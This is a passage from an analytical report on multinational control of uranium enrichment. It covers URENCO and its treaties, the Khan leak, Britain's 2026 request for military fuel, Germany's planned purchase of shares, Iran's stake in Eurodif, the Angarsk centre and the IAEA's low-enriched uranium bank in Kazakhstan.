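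After ten years any partner may leave on one year's notice. The weapons clauses, the safeguards and the secrecy rules then stay in force until the governments agree on replacements. The partners must negotiate what happens to the plants, and nothing obliges a departing host to give up the centrifuges on its territory. Disputes go to the Joint Committee, then to the governments, and then to arbitration, unless another partner objects on security grounds. A dispute over whether a partner was preparing to misuse its plant might therefore never reach a tribunal.

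### The Enrichment Technology Company and the plants abroad

In the early 2000s the French company Areva (now Orano) wanted to replace Eurodif's gaseous diffusion plant, so it acquired half of URENCO's centrifuge business, which became the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). ETC develops and builds the centrifuges, and URENCO and Orano buy them. The two companies compete in selling enrichment, as European competition law requires.

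The four governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff on 12 July 2005 to bring France under rules like those of Almelo, and it took effect a year later. The treaty, published in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), creates a Quadripartite Committee that also decides by unanimity. France agreed that no plant on its soil using ETC technology would make weapons-grade uranium for weapons, whoever ran the plant, and that every such plant would stay under IAEA safeguards. Britain accepted neither condition. The corresponding Almelo clause applies to the joint enterprises, so a British government is free to build a plant outside them. The Cardiff treaty runs until mid-2036 and then renews every ten years unless one government gives notice.

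Under the treaty, holding shares in ETC also gives nobody a right to its classified information. National security agencies must promptly report any loss or suspected leak to the Quadripartite Committee, investigate it, and tell the other governments what they found. Hibbs and Rengifo describe the enrichment plants as "black boxes" because the firms running them have no access to the technology inside. But they also found some "gray" areas, where ETC had shared limited design information with nuclear regulators checking safety and with people building the centrifuges.

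URENCO's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, runs on this basis. The 1992 Treaty of Washington extended the Almelo conditions to it, and a small number of people at the American regulator and at URENCO's local subsidiary received classified design information. The Treaty of Paris (opening reproduced in Laka Foundation, *Treaty of Paris*, 2011) would have allowed a second American plant, owned by Areva, which was still unbuilt when Hibbs and Rengifo wrote. The United States already had nuclear weapons and had enriched uranium itself, so there these rules mostly protect European secrets. They would matter more for latency in a host country that could not build centrifuges itself.

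### What joint ownership did to latency

The partnership left large enrichment plants in two states without nuclear weapons. *Der Bund will bei Urenco einsteigen*, an article on a German investors' website, cites the federal government as putting Gronau's capacity at up to 4,500 tonnes of separative work a year. That is 4.5 million SWU, or 36 times the capacity of the one-reactor plant in the earlier worked example. In theory, Gronau could turn natural uranium into a significant quantity of HEU about every ten hours, and one-hundredth of its capacity would be enough to produce eight a year. Germany shut its last power reactor in 2023, so the plant has no domestic reactors to supply, but its operating licence has no end date.

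The black-box rule keeps E.ON and RWE from learning how to build centrifuges, but it would be a weak barrier against a German government prepared to break its treaties. URENCO's research division is based in Gronau and ETC has a site at Jülich, so a good deal of the knowledge is in Germany, including in the heads of people who live there.

Germany and the Netherlands therefore already have enough separative capacity for a bomb, and the delay would come from adapting the cascades, removing the inspectors, and building the weapon. By Levite and Dalton's definitions, both countries look like latent states rather than hedging ones, since they run these plants without any known weapons plan. A later government that wanted a weapon could use the same plants.

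Joint ownership changed what a host government would have to do to use its enrichment plant for weapons. It would have to break its word to two neighbours as well as its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and seize a business that belongs partly to them. The Joint Committee must approve any major new URENCO plant, so the host could not openly build one suited to weapons through the company. Each partner also has a plant within its own borders. This is roughly the balance that the 1946 board wanted among the great powers, although the partners reached it by dividing up a business.

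URENCO's effect on latency depends on what would have happened without it. The more plausible alternative was two or three national industries, each with no foreign shareholders and no partner able to veto its exports or sites, since the treaty's preamble shows that all three countries had working centrifuge programmes before they signed. Compared with that, joint ownership probably made a host's plant a little less useful for a bomb, even though the shared research gave every partner better centrifuges. If West Germany and the Netherlands would instead have kept buying American fuel indefinitely, URENCO gave them a capacity they would not otherwise have had.

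### The Khan theft

URENCO's worst proliferation failure was a leak through a contractor's employee, not a diversion by a partner. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work for the Dutch side of the consortium. In 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge documents at Almelo. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with what he had copied and soon took charge of the country's enrichment programme, based at Kahuta.

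Pakistan based its first production centrifuge, the P-1, on a Dutch design and its successor, the P-2, on a German one. Khan then built a network of suppliers that sold designs, parts and complete machines abroad. Iran filled its plant at Natanz with a version of the P-1. Libya and North Korea were also customers, and in 2004 Khan admitted on Pakistani television that he had passed on the technology. Hibbs and Rengifo add that Iraqi agents also stole URENCO technology for a secret weapons programme.

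Pakistan's Kahuta plant shows why leaked technology mattered so much more than the risk of a URENCO partner seizing the plant it hosted. By Yudin's figures, Kahuta has about a thousandth of URENCO's present capacity, but that is enough to make around three significant quantities of HEU a year. Pakistan needed no share in a European plant and no European uranium. Once it had the drawings and a list of companies that could make the parts, the Almelo treaty's committee could not stop it with a veto.

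### A "disaster for nonproliferation"?

In March 2011 the physicist Frank von Hippel proposed in a newspaper article that all enrichment plants should come under multinational control, with URENCO as the starting model. He argued that shared control makes it harder for any one country to divert material, and that a worldwide rule would make it harder for countries like Iran to justify national plants.

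Joshua Pollack, a non-proliferation specialist, replied the next month in *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (2011). He asked whether there had ever been "a bigger disaster for nonproliferation" than URENCO. He named Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea as unintended beneficiaries of its centrifuge technology, and thought there were probably others. Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons. Hibbs and Rengifo confirm Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya, and North Korea got the technology through the Khan network. Pollack's short article gives no details for Brazil.

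Pollack's second example was Eurochemic, a multinational consortium that ran a reprocessing plant in Belgium. Citing Hibbs's reporting from 1994, he wrote that Eurochemic had published schematic blueprints, flow charts and operating results as early as 1970, and that North Korea drew its reprocessing technology from this work. He called this more of a giveaway than a theft. He thought multinational consortia remained attractive "on paper", but that their supporters had yet to explain why they had gone so wrong.

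The charge is fair about where the technology came from, but it does not settle whether joint ownership caused the leaks. The Dutch invented their own design, and Khan worked for a Dutch contractor, so a purely national programme with equally loose security could have lost it in the same way. The German design is a stronger case for Pollack, because the partnership was the only reason German documents were in Almelo. Pooling meant that each country's secrets were only as safe as the least careful partner's contractor kept them. Eurochemic's members chose to be open, and a national laboratory that published as freely would have done as much harm.

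Hibbs and Rengifo, writing about the proposed sale rather than replying to Pollack, argue that URENCO has since fixed the problem. They report that all the Almelo governments have shared a data protection system since at least the mid-1990s, backed by counter-intelligence and police services. Committees with no shareholder members are responsible for secrecy. Hibbs and Rengifo call the controls "relatively robust" and quote a European enrichment expert who expected the Dutch to refuse any shareholder request that raised a serious proliferation concern.

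That describes well-designed rules, but it cannot show that nobody has got round them, and Khan's theft took years to become widely known. Better rules now would not undo the earlier leak either. URENCO's record is much better on von Hippel's narrower claim, because neither Pollack nor Hibbs and Rengifo report any case in which a partner diverted uranium from one of its plants. URENCO in the 1970s shows that a consortium can watch its members well and still fail to keep secrets from outsiders.

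### Britain's request for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that the British government had formally asked for its help "to re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes". The company stressed that this was the government's requirement and not its own initiative. In November 2024 ministers had told Parliament, in the UK Government's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), that they were exploring such a fuel cycle and would keep it consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with Britain's 1995 voluntary moratorium on making fissile material for weapons.

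The fuel is for British submarines, whose reactors burn weapons-grade uranium. In *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, connects the British plan to doubts about future American deliveries. It reports that Britain stopped making military HEU at Capenhurst in 1962 and has since relied on the United States under a 1958 defence agreement. The United States ended all HEU production in 1992, has no plant able to resume it, and fuels its own navy from old stocks. It has only recently ordered a pilot plant.

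The panel then worked through the Almelo and Cardiff treaties and found that they make military enrichment in Britain awkward but not illegal.

| What Britain might do | What the treaties provide | What could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Have URENCO make uranium for warheads | Almelo, Article VI, forbids it | The ban itself |
| Have URENCO make submarine fuel in its existing Capenhurst plant | No ban; the plant stays on the safeguards list, but Britain could withdraw the military material | The other partners, within URENCO |
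| Build a separate military plant with ETC centrifuges | Outside Article III, which covers commercial enrichment, and outside URENCO's safeguards | Dutch, German or French votes within ETC |
| Make uranium for warheads in that separate plant | No ban on a state that already has nuclear weapons | The same votes, and Britain's voluntary moratorium |

The panel thinks a separate plant is the most practical course. It notes that both government committees can refuse centrifuges to outsiders, but neither has an explicit power to refuse them to one of its own members. An objecting partner would have to instruct its representatives inside ETC, which URENCO and Orano own equally, to vote against the supply. That would be an internal company decision, and the public might never learn the reasons for it.

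The Almelo treaty may pose another legal obstacle, which the panel does not discuss. Article IV allows a government to use information received through the collaboration only for the collaboration's purposes, "except as may otherwise be agreed". The Cardiff treaty has a similar clause. A lawyer in Berlin or The Hague could argue that a military plant needs such an agreement. The argument would be weaker if ETC delivered finished machines and British officials never handled the designs.

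On the day of URENCO's announcement, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2026) that when URENCO was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. He wrote that URENCO was obliged to cooperate and that its involvement was compatible with international law. He added that the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies.

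No article of the treaty contains the reservation that Berendsen described, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials could not tell whether anyone wrote it down at the time. He also did not name the clause that obliges URENCO to help. The most likely one is perhaps the supply rule in Article III, which requires the enterprises to fill orders from customers in the partner countries if funding is available, and does not exclude defence ministries. If the Dutch reading is correct, a partner that disliked the project could not lawfully have refused it, and its control over URENCO does not extend to the most sensitive thing the company has been asked to do. If the panel is right that partners can vote against supplying the centrifuges, the Dutch government had a choice but presented it as an obligation.

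Laka accused Berendsen of abandoning the strict separation of civil and military nuclear work, according to junge Welt. Laka feared that Capenhurst could enrich to any level the British defence ministry wanted, with no outside control. The Dutch government replied that Capenhurst would take part but the plants at Almelo and Gronau would not. The panel is concerned about precedent, because Britain would be making weapons-grade uranium again while asking others to trust that none of it went into warheads, and it would need some way to prove that.

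### Germany's answer, and its plan to buy in

In July Rita Schwarzelühr-Sutter, a state secretary in the German environment ministry, told the Left party that the British plans complied with international law, in particular the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo. Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*, a Swedish business report, quotes her answer. She added that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco* reports that Mareike Hermeier, a Left member of the German parliament, pointed out that the Almelo treaty's unanimity requirement amounts to a veto and asked what position the government had taken towards London.

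In November, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the German government wanted to buy the third of URENCO owned by E.ON and RWE to gain influence in European nuclear deterrence. Reuters' *L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON* adds that talks with Britain and the Netherlands had already begun and that nobody expected a deal before mid-2027. An unexplained €4 billion for shares in energy companies had just appeared in the draft 2027 budget, which the Bundestag was due to settle in the week of 23 November. The economics ministry declined to confirm the planned purchase.

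There seem to have been several motives. The utilities have wanted to sell for more than a decade, and owning a company that enriches uranium for submarines suits them even less. According to Dagens PS, the German business daily Handelsblatt reported that Berlin acted at Britain's request and wanted to keep the shares from another buyer. taz's *Heftige Kritik an Urenco-Verstaatlichung* mentions a possible American bid.

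Roderich Kiesewetter, a defence specialist in the governing CDU, called the purchase sensible because Germany could not rely on the American nuclear umbrella forever, and he linked it to a future European security structure. Mona Neubaur, the Green deputy premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Gronau is, said that the reports stunned her and that a turn from energy towards military use went against Germany's interests.

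None of this is a German bomb programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1990 agreement that opened the way to reunification both bar Germany from nuclear weapons. Deutschlandfunk's *Bund will nach Medienberichten bei Atomfirma Urenco einsteigen* (2026) states that the country is not seeking them and relies on French and British deterrence. Article VI of the Almelo treaty would bind the government as a shareholder just as it does now, and the purchase would add no centrifuges at Gronau.

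It would give the federal government a direct vote in URENCO, and through URENCO in ETC. Until now the government has had to work through two private companies and its seat on the Joint Committee. Owning a stake to gain influence over deterrence also differs from owning one to secure reactor fuel, even if the deterrent is British. Other governments that judge latency by a state's intentions would have a little more reason to ask about Germany's.

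Hermeier asked the German government whether the research division in Gronau or the ETC site in Jülich was helping the British programme. taz reports that the government refused to answer, citing state interest and secrecy, and would not let members of the Bundestag see the documents even in the parliament's secure reading room.

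## Shares in a plant abroad: Eurodif and Angarsk

Each of URENCO's partners ended up with a plant on its own soil and access to the knowledge needed to build more. A government can instead buy a share in a plant in another country, which the host's staff run with technology that the shareholders never see. The share entitles the government to part of the output, a vote in the company and sometimes a dividend. Two ventures have worked this way. France founded Eurodif in 1973, and Iran soon joined as a partner. In 2007, Russia and Kazakhstan set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia.

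This form of joint ownership adds the least to a partner's latency, and the two hosts, France and Russia, already had nuclear weapons. The shareholder's only gain in latency comes from its LEU, which shortens further enrichment if it arrives as gas rather than finished fuel. In the earlier worked example, a secret plant of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 13 months to make a significant quantity of HEU from natural uranium, but only about three from LEU. The state would still have to build that plant and keep inspectors from noticing that the LEU was gone.

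A shareholder in an enrichment plant abroad depends on the host country for its fuel. If it quarrelled with the host, the government could refuse to let the enriched uranium leave, whereas a URENCO partner that quarrelled with the others would still have centrifuges running at home.

### American terms in the 1970s

When France founded Eurodif, West European utilities still bought most of their enrichment from the United States, which kept changing the terms. In 1971 the United States offered to share its gaseous diffusion technology with a multinational group (Scheinman, *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, 2004, first published 1981). The group would have had to commit to building a plant before seeing the classified information it needed to judge the offer. The Europeans refused, suspecting a ploy to stop them from becoming competitors. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger dropped that condition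 and added centrifuge technology to the offer, but by then URENCO was running and Eurodif was starting, and few governments were interested.

That summer the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American plants, stopped signing new long-term enrichment contracts. It had already promised all the capacity it expected to have, and it made some previously accepted orders conditional. Eurodif had already been founded by then, but the halt gave its partners a good reason to stay.

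The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 changed the terms for customers who already had contracts. Congress required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities in order to import American nuclear fuel, and told the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements. India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, refused these safeguards and lost the fuel that the United States had promised in 1963 for its reactors at Tarapur. France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

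Washington had defensible reasons both times, since it was short of capacity in 1974 and trying to limit the spread of weapons in 1978. But a foreign utility with only a contract could do little about either change. A part-owner of a plant could hope for better treatment, and Iran's experience with Eurodif is the best test of whether it would get it.

### How Eurodif worked

Eurodif built a single gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin, in southern France, which began operating in 1979. According to Scheinman, each member invested in proportion to the share of the output it wanted, and France alone held the technology for the porous barriers. The members shared other technology and divided up the orders for ordinary equipment, so their industries got some business from the project.

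The shares in Eurodif changed over the years. An official report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* lists France with 28%, Italy with 25%, and Belgium and Spain with 11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian, so Iran indirectly held 10% of Eurodif. Iran was also to have 20% of Coredif, a second plant that the partners studied but never built.

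Owning a share could be a burden. Italy built fewer reactors than planned and could not use its share of the uranium, but still had to take it and pay for it. Some Italian politicians wanted to leave Eurodif altogether. In 1980 the French partner, Cogema, agreed to buy part of Italy's holding, which cut Italy's share from 23% to 16% and, by Scheinman's figures, raised Cogema's to 51%. After that, the foreign shareholders together could not outvote France on decisions that needed only a simple majority.

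Sources differ on how well Eurodif's foreign partners could judge what they were voting on. Scheinman thought they had the data they needed, but Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* argues that partners without access to the technology might struggle to decide on matters such as investment in new equipment. It adds that French law alone governed Eurodif, whereas URENCO rests on a treaty. URENCO's partners could use that treaty against one another. When West Germany arranged to sell URENCO uranium to Brazil in 1975, the Dutch thought the conditions too weak and made the Germans negotiate stricter ones. Neither account suggests that a minority shareholder in Eurodif could have done the same to France.

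Scheinman nevertheless considered Eurodif the better model for non-proliferation, because management, operation and technology all stayed with the host. He expected it to appeal mainly to states that wanted fuel and cared little about learning the technology. He also pointed out that Eurodif, like URENCO, did not require members to renounce enrichment at home.

### Iran's claim after 1979

In 1974 the shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif plant. According to Arms Control Today, the loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. At the 8 million SWU a year that the magazine gives for Eurodif, a tenth would have fuelled about six large reactors. Iran then planned to build 23,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, according to *Iran Going Nuclear?* (Soltanieh 2006),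 by Iran's former ambassador to the IAEA. Its share of Eurodif's output would have met a little over a quarter of the planned stations' needs. Iran had also signed fuel contracts with the United States and Germany, so it was not relying on France alone.

The revolution came in 1979, the year the plant started. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, and his government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. France claimed compensation for the enrichment the shah had ordered, and Iran demanded its loan back with interest. A commercial court in Paris froze Iran's stake and suspended the repayments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986).

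Iran challenged the freeze, arguing that a French court could not seize a foreign state's assets. According to the summary of the French Court of Cassation's decision in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, the Paris Court of Appeal accepted this argument in April 1982. It reasoned that the money, once repaid, would be Iranian public funds, even though the loan had paid for a commercial plant. Eurodif and Sofidif appealed to the Court of Cassation, which decided in their favour.

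France began repaying the loan in 1986. Pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon were holding French hostages, which gave France another reason to settle, and French officials said repeatedly that they hoped Iran would help to free them once the two governments had resolved the loan dispute. On 29 October the French Foreign Ministry announced an agreement. France repaid a first $330 million, and in May 1987 the Iranian parliament approved sending the dispute to international arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*, in an oil-industry newsletter. MEES's *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan* (1987) reports that a French spokesman hinted at a second instalment that December, shortly after the two governments had apparently agreed to let each other's embassy staff go home.

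By July 1991 a final accord was ready for signature. Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, then asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal, and France refused, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The newspapers pointed out that Iran had no working nuclear power station. France, which was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, maintained that the old supply contract had expired in 1990.

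The same autumn, an arbitration court in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies 4.06 billion francs ($716 million) for a power station order it had cancelled after the revolution, as reported in MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991). That award was separate from the Eurodif claim, which the two governments settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion in all for the 1974 loan, including interest. Depending on when France paid the instalments, the interest was roughly 3% a year, well below American inflation over the period.

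Iran kept its shares but lost its claim to the enriched uranium under the 1991 agreements, which also gave it no access to technology, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement by French Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson on Iran's Position* (2007). Sofidif only sat on Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends. The dividends stopped when the UN Security Council froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation in resolution 1737, and in 2007 the French government was refusing to let Sofidif pay Iran.

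Soltanieh complained that Iran had not received "even a gram" from the plant, and Iranian officials have used the episode to argue for national enrichment. He wrote that Iran desperately needed the uranium for its research reactor in Tehran, but by his own account that reactor's original fuel was 93% enriched, and Eurodif sold low-enriched fuel for power stations. Iran also broke the contract first, and when it asked for uranium again it had no power reactor that could use it. The case shows that a shareholder can lose its rights when relations with the host go bad, but it does not show a supplier abandoning a reliable customer.

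For anyone worried about an Iranian bomb, the arrangement worked as it should when France refused to deliver the uranium. Iran had by then begun buying centrifuge designs and parts through Khan's network, and a stock of French LEU would have given it a head start on making weapons-grade material. But a host that can withhold uranium to prevent proliferation can also withhold it in a trade dispute, and a buyer cannot know in advance whether it will.

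### The Angarsk centre

In January 2006 President Vladimir Putin proposed a system of international centres that would provide nuclear fuel services, including enrichment, to any country that kept its non-proliferation commitments. *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk* (Loukianova, 2008), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, traces the idea to Russia's offer of joint enrichment to Iran a few months earlier. Russia also had commercial motives. Loukianova quotes a nuclear industry official who thought the venture could "reinvigorate" the Russian industry, and *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (Ruchkin, 2007) lists wider use of nuclear energy as the centre's first aim and reducing proliferation risk as its second.

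Russia and Kazakhstan signed the agreement founding the Angarsk centre on 10 May 2007. The fullest account of the centre is by Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear analyst, in a 2011 volume that Yudin edited. The centre is a joint-stock company that owns no centrifuges. It reserves capacity at an existing Russian plant, the Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Complex. The plant had a capacity of about 2.6 million SWU a year, of which 600,000 was reserved, enough to refuel about five large reactors. Foreign specialists have no access to the technology, and article 9 of the agreement bars Russia from transferring any to the centre or its members. The centre might later buy up to a quarter of the plant.

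Any government may join the Angarsk centre by signing an agreement and naming a company to hold its shares, provided that all existing members approve. Kazakhstan took 10% in 2007 and Ukraine took 10% in 2010. Armenia joined in 2012, paying 2.6 million roubles, or about $77,500, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* (2012). Russia kept 70% and intended never to go below half plus one share. The company's total capital was 26 million roubles, about $1 million. At those prices, shareholders were buying access to enrichment services, whereas Iran had helped pay for the Eurodif plant.

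Each 10% share guaranteed its holder 60,000 SWU a year at market prices and came with dividends and the usual shareholder votes. World Nuclear News reported that Ukraine expected a better price than it would otherwise have paid. A member could ask for more SWU if others left their quotas unused, but could not resell the uranium on the open market. Russia also keeps a separate reserve of LEU at Angarsk, which states outside the company can use.

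Sources disagree about whether members of the Angarsk centre had to give up enrichment. Loukianova wrote that the centre's charter required it. Khlopkov, who cites the founding agreement article by article, found no restriction on national programmes, and his reading is better supported. Russia's own description to the IAEA, in *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007), calls the centre "oriented chiefly" to states that do not enrich. The IAEA's web page *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* also gives the aim as assured access without restricting national programmes. The governments designed the centre for states without enrichment plants, but members are not barred from building them.

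### How little the centre sold

The centre completed its first delivery in December 2008, under a pilot contract meant to test customs, insurance and transport. It did not name the customer. In February 2011 that was still its only contract for enriched uranium, because of who its members were. Kazakhstan had no reactors, and Russian suppliers already met Russia's needs. Only Ukraine, with 15 reactors, was a potential regular customer.

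In 2012 Ukraine's state nuclear fuel company signed a contract to send natural uranium to the Angarsk centre for enrichment, after which the Russian company TVEL would make the enriched product into fuel assemblies. World Nuclear News expected the first shipment by the end of that year. Ukraine's full quota would have covered only about 3% of the country's needs. Ukraine already bought most of its fuel from TVEL with enrichment included in the price, so the arrangement was mainly a new contract for a small part of an existing trade.

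| Shareholder | Yearly claim | Power reactors at the time | Share of needs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 10% of Eurodif | 800,000 SWU | None working | None to cover |
| Kazakhstan, 10% of Angarsk | 60,000 SWU | None | None to cover |
| Ukraine, 10% of Angarsk | 60,000 SWU | 15 | About 3% |
| Armenia, 10% of Angarsk | 60,000 SWU | One, of about 400 megawatts | All |

The claims assume that Eurodif ran at the 8 million SWU given earlier, and the last column uses the worked example's 125,000 SWU per 1,000 megawatts. Only Armenia's share matched its needs.

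Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Whether or not Ukraine is still registered as holding its 10% share, the plant is in a country at war with it, and Ukraine has turned to the American company Westinghouse for its reactor fuel. Iran lost the use of its Eurodif share after its own revolution and cancellation. Ukraine had done nothing comparable, yet its share became a guarantee that no Ukrainian government could safely rely on.

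Few other countries joined the centre. Uzbekistan declined in 2007, and a government source said the country had its "own vision of the matter". By late 2008 Russian officials had also raised membership with Japan, South Korea, China, South Africa and several European countries, but none had committed. Khlopkov reported talks with Jordan, Mongolia and Vietnam in 2011. The IAEA's page on the centre lists only Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia as members.

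Kazakhstan had a larger stake in a second company with a similar name, the Uranium Enrichment Center, a commercial venture with Russia that dates from 2006. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, owned half of it. The partners considered adding capacity for the venture at Angarsk, shelved the plan in 2010, and used a plant at Novouralsk in the Urals. By January 2020 Kazatomprom had sold all but one of its shares to TVEL, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia*. It kept the last share to continue cooperating with Rosatom. The sale did not affect the Angarsk centre, in which the panel described both countries as still active.

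### Did a share replace a national plant?

Among the Angarsk shareholders, Ukraine comes closest to having given up an enrichment plan. Loukianova reports that Ukraine had considered enriching its own uranium, and cites a trade report from January 2007 about steps towards a national fuel cycle. That June it signed a memorandum on joining the centre. The timing suggests a connection, but 60,000 SWU a year was too little to replace a plant for 15 reactors. If anything weakened the case for a Ukrainian plant, it was the cost of building one and the ordinary Russian supply Ukraine was already buying.

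Kazakhstan had a different motive, since it held about a fifth of the world's uranium ore and could have earned more by selling it enriched. Some observers doubted that it would forgo its own enrichment plant, but Loukianova writes that it committed to forgo one. However, it had no such plant in 2007, and taking half of a Russian venture was a much cheaper way into the business than building a plant without the technology. Armenia, with one small reactor, had no economic reason to enrich.

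The record of Eurodif's European members is somewhat more encouraging. Belgium, Italy and Spain have never built commercial enrichment plants, although Eurodif's terms did not forbid it. But they could also buy from URENCO, the United States and later Russia, and they had American protection and little reason to want a bomb. It is therefore hard to credit their Eurodif shares with much of this.

Of the shareholders in the two ventures, only Iran went on to build an enrichment plant, and its financial stake was the largest after those of the hosts and perhaps Italy. It still owned 10% of Eurodif while it was installing centrifuges at Natanz. Russia repeatedly invited Iran to join the Angarsk centre, but Loukianova found no sign that Iran had seriously considered the offer.

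## Fuel banks: reserves for states whose supply is cut off

A fuel bank requires less of a government than Eurodif or Angarsk did, because the government buys no shares and uses the bank only if its ordinary supply fails. The idea goes back to 1953, when US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that governments contribute uranium to a bank run by an international agency. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA called for new ways to assure fuel supply. About a dozen proposals followed over the next four years, according to Tariq Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official. Four reserves or guarantees now exist, and the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan is the most international of them.

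### From a private offer to a full warehouse

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) offered the IAEA $50 million towards a stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU), with money from the investor Warren Buffett. According to the IAEA announcement, the offer depended on two things happening within two years. The agency had to approve the reserve, and member states had to add $100 million in cash or uranium. NTI left the location, the structure and the rules of access to the IAEA and its members.

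Both conditions took longer than two years. Pledges passed $100 million by May 2009, and the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010. NTI declared its conditions fulfilled that day, more than two years after its deadline. The Japanese research agency JAEA lists the other donors as the United States ($49 million), the European Union (€24.4 million), Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates ($10 million each), Norway ($5 million) and Kazakhstan ($400,000 and the site). Donations totaled about $150 million, which the IAEA expects to cover the bank's costs until 2036. None of it came from the agency's regular budget, so members that disliked the project did not have to pay for it.

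Kazakhstan offered to host the bank in July 2011. It is the world's largest producer of natural uranium, and its Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk (also called Oskemen) had handled nuclear material for decades. The negotiations still took nearly three and a half years. Rauf blames inexperience on both sides, along with the IAEA's demands.

The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed a host agreement in August 2015, and the text appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or expropriate it. The agency pays one euro a year for storage. The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless either side gives at least a year's notice.

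Legal immunity protects the stock only if Kazakhstan honors it. At the 655 kg of LEU per significant quantity in the earlier worked example, the 90 tonnes would be enough feed for about 137 significant quantities. But Kazakhstan could do little with the stock because it has no enrichment plant.

The IAEA signed purchase contracts in November 2018. Orano delivered 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019, and Kazatomprom delivered the remaining 28 on 10 December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan*. Kazatomprom's uranium was mined in Kazakhstan but enriched at a Russian plant, so Russia enriched nearly half of a reserve meant to protect states from political cut-offs.

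### What 90 tonnes covers

IAEA pages sometimes describe the stock as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which would contain only about 61 tonnes of uranium. JAEA gives 90 tonnes of uranium. That figure fits better with the IAEA article *Fully Stocked and Operational*, in which Jawerth writes that the stock is enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three reloads.

Three reloads of 30 tonnes would run such a reactor for about three years, or four and a half at the 20 tonnes a year used in the earlier worked example. A country with five reactors of this size would use up the stock in seven to eleven months. A country with 15, as Ukraine had before the war, would use it up in two and a half to three and a half months. By Rauf's count, the world market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than 1% of a year's trade.

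A reload must also have the right enrichment for the reactor. Rauf outlined a stock of three grades that could supply at least one reload for every reactor design then on the market. More than half would be at 4.95%, about a third at 3.2%, and a few tonnes at 1.6%. A bank with this stock could help almost any customer once, but it would have less than 90 tonnes to offer each one.

One large customer could empty the bank. The IAEA would then have to buy replacement uranium, and the original purchase took about a year from contract to delivery. If several states lost their supply at the same time, the bank could do very little for most of them.

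### How a withdrawal would work

A withdrawal begins when a state tells the IAEA that a power plant has lost its supply of LEU. The IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank* requires that "exceptional circumstances" have disrupted the supply and that the state be unable to get LEU from the market, another government or by any other means.

The state also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA must have reported no diversion of declared material there in its latest yearly safeguards report, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning the state. The state does not need the Additional Protocol, as NTI points out, so the agency could release LEU to a country where it is less likely to find a secret plant than it would be with the protocol in force.

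The Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed, so the Board does not vote on each case. This partly protects applicants from a hostile majority, but a government that wanted to block a request could still press the Board to take up a safeguards question about the applicant, which would make the applicant ineligible.

Under the 2009 proposal for the bank, the Director General would have had to establish that a disruption had no technical or commercial cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that he could, because the IAEA does not know what fuel contracts say and has no authority to rule on whether either side has broken them. A supplier that wanted to punish a customer could describe the stoppage as a dispute over payment. The present wording, "exceptional circumstances", gives the Director General more discretion but the applicant less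 certainty.

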